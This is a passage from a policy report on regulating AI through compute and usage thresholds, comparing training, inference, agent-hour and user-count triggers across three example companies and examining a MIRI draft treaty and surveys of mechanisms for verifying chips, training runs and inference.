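Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that this kind of trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring new duties. They add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that a dangerous property may emerge during training, before anyone can run a full test. Having a government body choose and run the tests, as the National Security Agency does for cyber capability under Order 14409, would reduce the incentive to avoid looking, but a dangerous property could still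 emerge before a full test.

### Reporting total inference

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues argue that regulators may underestimate a model's real-world impact if they leave out inference. They would include inference in any measure of performance, but they don't propose a threshold. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have the custodians of AI hardware report the total computation used for both training and running AI to a national and an international agency. Developers would have to meet international standards above one level of computation, and the law would forbid work above a higher level. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

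The best reason to collect these totals is that they measure exposure. Officials could also divide the number of incidents by reported agent-hours to tell whether a fall in incidents meant that agents were becoming safer or that people were using them less.

The main objection is that a total doesn't show what the computing was for. Dogwood's 10,000 assignments take 3.2 × 10²² FLOP a month. If each of Birch's users exchanges 5,000 tokens a day with a model that has 40 billion active parameters, Birch uses 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP a month, 15 times as much as Dogwood. If Cedar's model has 300 billion active parameters and each agent writes 50 tokens a second, Cedar uses at least 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP a month would cover Cedar alone. A threshold low enough to include Dogwood would also cover a chatbot like Birch's with only 2.7 million daily users.

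Small models that use a lot of inference compute per task can therefore stay under a limit on total inference as well as one on training. Dogwood stands out for how much compute it uses per task, which a total across all its tasks doesn't show.

### Combining triggers

A law can join triggers with "and", which narrows its coverage, or with "or", which widens it. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both, including a rule for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and spend a set amount each year. They also suggest using the models a company has trained to decide whether the law covers it, then regulating everything the company does. One version would cover any developer that has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP or at least $100 million worth of compute.

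The table applies the proposals to the three companies. The thresholds for tests, inference, agent-hours and users are illustrative.

| Trigger | Dogwood: small model, heavy inference | Birch: weak model, many users | Cedar: strong internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | No | No | In 2025 and 2026 only |
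| Half the tasks completed with 1 million tokens each | No | No | Yes |
| Half the tasks completed with 50 million tokens each | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference above 10²⁴ FLOP a month | No | No | Yes |
| More than 10 million agent-hours a month | No | No | Yes |
| More than 5 million monthly users | No | Yes | No |
| 10²⁶ FLOP **and** $1 billion a year | No | No | In 2025 and 2026 only |
| 10²⁶ FLOP **or** 50-million-token test **or** 5 million users | Yes | Yes | Yes |

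The rule in the last row covers all three companies. The argument for it is that each test covers what the others miss. The objection is that it would impose the same duties on companies that pose different risks. Birch, for example, might have to guard its weights against foreign spies, although nobody would gain much by stealing them. Lawmakers could avoid this by attaching different duties to each trigger. Companies that exceed the user count could be required to study bias and dependence, and those that meet the capability test could be required to have stronger security. This would make the law longer, and officials would have to check several quantities instead of one.

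### A treaty with three training thresholds

Some researchers would replace today's thresholds with much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans until researchers know how to make it safe.

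| Activity | Threshold | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring; approved methods only |
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of chips | More than 16 H100 equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

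Approval would require written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and less than the compute used to train several good models of 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They chose a low threshold because they think setting it too high is far more dangerous than setting it too low, and because better algorithms will make future models trained with the same compute more capable. Extra inference can also make these models more capable, and Ruiloba Portilla advises taking this into account when setting the thresholds.

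The separate limit on post-training addresses models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so no treaty could stop people from using them. Scher and colleagues think the limit could still prevent large improvements to them.

### How the treaty handles existing chips

Within 120 days, each country would have to move all clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents into declared facilities or bring their existing sites under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

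The chip limit restricts computing capacity to help enforce the training limits. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, would take about a week to reach the 10²² operations that require approval and about two years to reach the 10²⁴ that are banned.

Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors should track old chips as well as new ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Even if rapid production soon made old chips a small share, 1,000 hidden H100s could still perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days at 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The treaty would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and the leading countries could cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling.

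Better algorithms would steadily weaken these limits. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, officials would have to cut the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three to keep the same protection. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. This is its most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for the agreement and propose building up to it in stages.

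### How the treaty handles inference

The treaty would let people keep running existing models. Inspectors would mainly check that chips were doing inference and not training. With 2025 algorithms, chips in a training run exchange far more data than chips that serve a finished model, so slow network connections could restrict a cluster to inference. Reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference, which makes training harder to distinguish from inference.

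Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They accepted weaker verification of existing models because, as of August 2025, those models didn't obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence very much. If models could automate AI research, they write, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI, makes the treaty's light treatment of inference harder to defend than it was in 2025.

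Under the treaty, Dogwood would have needed approval to train its model but could then run it indefinitely. Birch and Cedar could not train their models again, because both training runs exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, but they could keep running the models if they predated the treaty. The ban on research would still apply to Cedar's agents. To enforce it, inspectors would have to know what 100,000 agents were working on, and they couldn't learn that from chip counts and network speeds.

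### Evidence about training, chips and use

In an April 2026 survey of hardware mechanisms, Ansari rates billing records as the most immediately available evidence about training. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected. Egan and Heim have proposed that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at data or code. Reaching a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, so a warning at half the threshold would come at 3.5 million. But the running total includes inference, so a busy chatbot would set off the same warning.

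Software can help tell the workloads apart. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who wants to mislead them. Power readings alone are weaker evidence because a climate simulation can also run at high power for weeks. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate.

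Meters inside the chips could count operations more directly. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If development started in 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. A treaty signed sooner would depend on human inspectors, as Scher and colleagues expect.

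| | Training run | Chips | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Chip-hours, power, network traffic | Sales records, serial numbers, the chips themselves | A usage record for each request |
| Who holds it | Developer or cloud provider | Manufacturer, seller and owner | Company that serves the model |
| Possible check | Compare reported FLOP with chip-hours | Visit the site and count | Audit the records or rerun a sample of the work |
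| Main gap | Training on a company's own hardware | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Models that people run privately |

Chips are the easiest of the three to verify because an inspector can count them after the fact, but small sites are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily locate a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

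### Twenty ways to govern inference

For evidence about use, the broadest survey is *Beyond Training*, in which Ansari assesses twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor it, for example by counting tokens. Seven verify claims about it, such as which model produced an answer. Seven enforce limits on it, such as how many requests a customer can send. Ansari's readiness scale has four levels:

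| Level | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or expansion | 2 |
| Requires research and development | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | An academic concept without a working product | 1 |

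The ratings rely on public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A technology rated "currently deployable" is on the market, but it may not give a regulator reliable evidence. For example, reports of capability tests are among the fifteen, but no provider protects the results against alteration. A regulator who adopted a fixed-budget test would have to trust the developer's report or repeat the test.

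Ansari rated all twenty mechanisms alone. A second person rated seven chosen at random, agreed on five and placed the other two one level lower. Both are among the fifteen, so by the second rater's ratings the total would be at most thirteen. Ansari reports a score of 0.74 for agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, but it falls to 0.53 if a one-level difference counts as a full disagreement. Seven mechanisms are too few to put much weight on either score.

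Ansari also judged how well each mechanism would work against developers, companies that run models, users, and people who modify models, each at three levels of resources. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources, and three against users with the resources of a state.

Ansari rates none of the mechanisms as adequate against a state that runs models itself. Seventeen are rated inadequate, and three are rated as partial protection: secure hardware that certifies which model is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on the rate of requests. These ratings are Ansari's alone, because the second rater checked only readiness. The overall finding is still convincing because most of the mechanisms are part of a commercial provider's service, and a state with its own data centers doesn't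 need a commercial provider. For the same reason, the partial rating for rate limits seems too high.

### What providers' records contain

Every large provider in Ansari's survey already counts the tokens in each request, mostly for billing. The records separate input tokens from output tokens, and often identify reasoning tokens and tokens cached from earlier requests. Regulators could therefore soon require monthly totals for each category, which would remove much of the ambiguity in a single token count. If providers linked the requests that belong to the same task, regulators could also find out how much inference customers use per task.

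Records of what people wrote are more limited. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out of having their content stored. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. An investigator who learned of an incident four months later might find the number of tokens but not the conversation. Records of where a request went generally identify the region that handled it but don't prove which machines processed it.

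A company that only rents out chips sees even less. It knows that Dogwood used 500 chips for a month, but not how many tokens they processed or for whom. Cedar would be even harder to check if it owned its chips, because only Cedar would have detailed records of its agents. An outside auditor could compare Cedar's reported agent-hours with its chip count and the chips' power use, but this would be only a rough check, as the earlier data-center example showed.

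### Privacy

Training a model mainly concerns its developer, while inference records can reveal what individual people ask. Ansari considers monitoring requests legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and notes that it is unsettled whether privacy laws would allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement needs.

How much privacy people lose depends on the trigger. Companies can report a monthly total of tokens or agent-hours without revealing anything about any one person, if the total covers enough customers. To count users, companies must recognise returning users but don't have to read their messages. Finding the few people who want to build a weapon requires a person or program to examine what users write.

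Some technical methods could verify claims without exposing content. Secure hardware can run a model in a sealed part of the chip and certify which model it ran, so an inspector need not see the questions. Ansari rates this as near-term, because the hardware exists but the providers surveyed don't yet offer it through their ordinary AI services. A zero-knowledge proof would show that a given model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights or the question, but producing one still takes far too much computing to be practical for the largest models.

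To protect company and government secrets, the MIRI treaty would let inspectors examine training code and data on site but not take copies. Military data centers could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues concede that countries might see this special treatment as unfair, which could weaken support for the treaty.

### Inference outside the large providers

None of these records covers a person who downloads open weights and runs them on private hardware. Ansari treats such use as a limit on the survey's coverage and doesn't rate it separately, so the finding that fifteen mechanisms are deployable applies only to commercial providers. If someone retrains a model to remove its built-in safeguards, a provider that hosts it can still filter its answers or suspend the account, but no outside party can do either when the model runs on a private machine.

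Distributed inference, which splits the work among machines in several places, is a partial exception. The network connecting the machines may have an operator that regulators can identify and ask for records. But if the sites are in different countries, each government may see only part of the activity. Many small sites can also run as much inference as one large data center while each stays below a reporting threshold. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues expect the heaviest users to need cloud services, which could check who their customers are. They also warn that oversight weakens as model use spreads.

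For private use, Ansari relies on controlling the hardware instead, but the MIRI treaty's chip limit, like the US limit on rented chips, still allows a lot of inference. The largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored has 16 H100s. At 20% of their peak speed, these could run between 130 and 450 agents on the earlier example model with 100 billion active parameters, depending on how much text the agents had to read, or about 94,000 to 330,000 agent-hours a month. At the illustrative rate of one serious error per million agent-hours, the agents would make one such error every three to eleven months on average.
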